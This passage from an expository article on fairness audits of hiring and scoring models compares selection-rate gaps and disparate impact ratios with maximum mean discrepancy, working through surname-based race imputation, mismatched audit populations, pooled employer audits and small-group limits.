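Overlap between confidence intervals is a lenient standard for comparing two groups. If two estimates have equal standard errors, their 95 percent intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas a direct test finds a significant difference at 2.8. With six groups there are fifteen pairs to compare, so requiring a somewhat larger difference is reasonable. But small groups have wide intervals, which overlap easily, so overlap alone is weak evidence that the system treats the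 groups equally.

LinkedIn knows the self-reported race of only about 6 percent of its US members. For the rest, it estimates a probability for each racial group from surname and location. Each person then counts towards every group in proportion to these probabilities. If $p_i$ is person $i$'s probability of belonging to a group and $y_i$ is the quantity under study, the group's average is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

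One team holds the probabilities and another holds the scores and outcomes. The teams combine these data in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's data on individuals.

This system could also estimate an MMD. The team with the scores would mark who reaches each of a series of thresholds, and the formula above would turn the encrypted marks into selection rates for each group. The company could then calculate the uniform-weight MMD from the decrypted rates.

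However, uncertain group membership would distort the result. Suppose two groups are equally large, surname and location identify everyone's group with 80 percent probability, and surname and location are unrelated to scores within each group. The estimated rate for group A is then 68 percent of A's true rate plus 32 percent of B's, and the reverse holds for group B. The estimated gap is only 36 percent of the true gap, so a difference of 20 percentage points appears as 7. MMD shrinks by the same factor, and squared MMD falls to 13 percent of its true value. Osoba and colleagues list bias in such estimates among the known limitations of their approach.

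### Auditing the wrong population

An outside auditor may not know who uses a system. To study the errors that result, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then measured the gap in its predictions between men and women using residents of other states. The true gap in California was 0.01. Estimates from the other states were wrong by about 0.13 on average, and those from six states would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

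Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a maximum acceptable gap of 0.2 between selection rates from the four-fifths rule. The two limits agree only when the higher selection rate is 1. Rates of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, meet the gap limit, but their ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

They also prove that if the auditor's population is at a total variation distance $\alpha$ from the real one, the measured gap can be wrong by $\alpha$. The error can be much larger for a small group. Suppose group B makes up 5 percent of applicants, and the auditor's data replace a fifth of group B with people who have different features but are otherwise correct. This changes 1 percent of the whole population, so $\alpha$ is 0.01, but group B's selection rate can change by 0.2.

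MMD is exposed to the same problem. Let $A$ and $B$ be the score distributions of the real applicants in each group, and $A'$ and $B'$ those in the auditor's data. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\mathrm{MMD}(A',B') - \mathrm{MMD}(A,B)\big| \le \mathrm{MMD}(A,A') + \mathrm{MMD}(B,B').$$

If the auditor's data for each group are a distance of 0.05 from the group's true distribution, the measured MMD can be wrong by up to 0.10. Sampling more people from the same unsuitable source narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing this error.

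The New York rule lets several employers share one audit based on their combined data, which creates a similar risk. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 | 85 of 200 | 0.47 |
| Combined | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 1.00 |

An audit that combines two employers can show perfect parity even if one selects men at a higher rate and the other selects women at a higher rate. The MMD on the combined decisions would then also be zero. An auditor can detect these differences only by also analysing each employer separately, which makes the samples smaller.

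Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply the data, to avoid errors about the population. The company would apply its model to its own records, then release either those records with noise added or synthetic records with similar statistics, so that the auditor cannot identify individuals. The synthetic records are designed to preserve the relationship between group, outcome and prediction. If the prediction is a yes-or-no decision, the auditor can estimate the threshold gap but not how the scores differ. An MMD audit would need the release to preserve each group's score distribution, and that extra detail makes privacy harder to protect. The auditor also has to trust the company to apply the model it actually uses.

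### Several groups and the direction of the disadvantage

With more than two groups, an auditor has to know which group is behind as well as how large the difference is. Ajarra and Basu define the disparity between groups $i$ and $j$ as the model's average output in $i$ minus its average output in $j$, without taking the absolute value, and then take the largest disparity over all ordered pairs. If three groups have selection rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 0.2, and the pair that produces it shows that the first group is the most favoured and the third the least.

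MMD has no sign, so the three pairwise MMDs alone would not rank the groups. With the uniform-weight kernel, the sign of the witness function's slope shows which group is ahead at each threshold. In pair B, the slope changes sign because each group is ahead over part of the range. But Ajarra and Basu's measure is zero for this pair because the mean scores are equal.

ALeBi also searches the model's inputs for the cause of a disparity. It selects cases to submit to the model and learns "bias probes", functions that compare the model's treatment of different groups. The probes identify the kinds of cases where the disparity is largest. A witness function could show a bank that two groups differ at scores between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas a probe could in principle show that the difference is concentrated among applicants with short credit histories. The second result would be more useful to the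 bank for changing its model.

### Choosing a measure for an audit

The practical differences between the two approaches are as follows:

| | Threshold gap or ratio | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Used in New York's audits and the US guidelines | None in the rules above |
| Units | Percentage points, or one rate divided by another | A root mean square gap with threshold weights, but no natural units with a Gaussian kernel |
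| Direction | Visible from the two rates | Requires the witness function |
| Data | Decisions are enough | Individual scores, or selection rates at many thresholds |
| Coverage | The thresholds that the auditor checks | Every threshold, but not equally, and some can have no weight |

There is a strong case for keeping selection rates as the main measure. They describe the decisions applicants receive, and an employer can convert a gap at its cut-off into a number of people. They also leave little room for choice in the calculation. If a rule required only "the MMD", a vendor could pick a wide Gaussian kernel and publish a reassuringly small number. A regulator would have to specify the kernel, the bandwidth and the scale of the scores, and then explain the result to people unfamiliar with kernels.

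The main weakness of this approach is that a disparity can lie away from the threshold an auditor checks, as in the example of normal distributions with different spreads. This is a serious problem for hiring tools, because a vendor sells the same tool to employers with different cut-offs. The vendor's auditor can't know them all, and an employer may later change its cut-off. A distributional measure is a useful check for differences that the standard test would miss.

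Neither approach works well for very small groups, such as the 17 Native American women in New York's example. Using all their scores doesn't make up for having so few people, and the upward bias of the plug-in MMD is largest when groups are this small.

A vendor could serve employers better by publishing each group's selection rate at, say, twenty thresholds. An employer could then find the ratio of selection rates at its own cut-off and see which group is selected less often, and a researcher could approximate the uniform-weight MMD. But for a category of four people, the table would nearly reveal each person's score, so the vendor would have to merge or omit the smallest categories.
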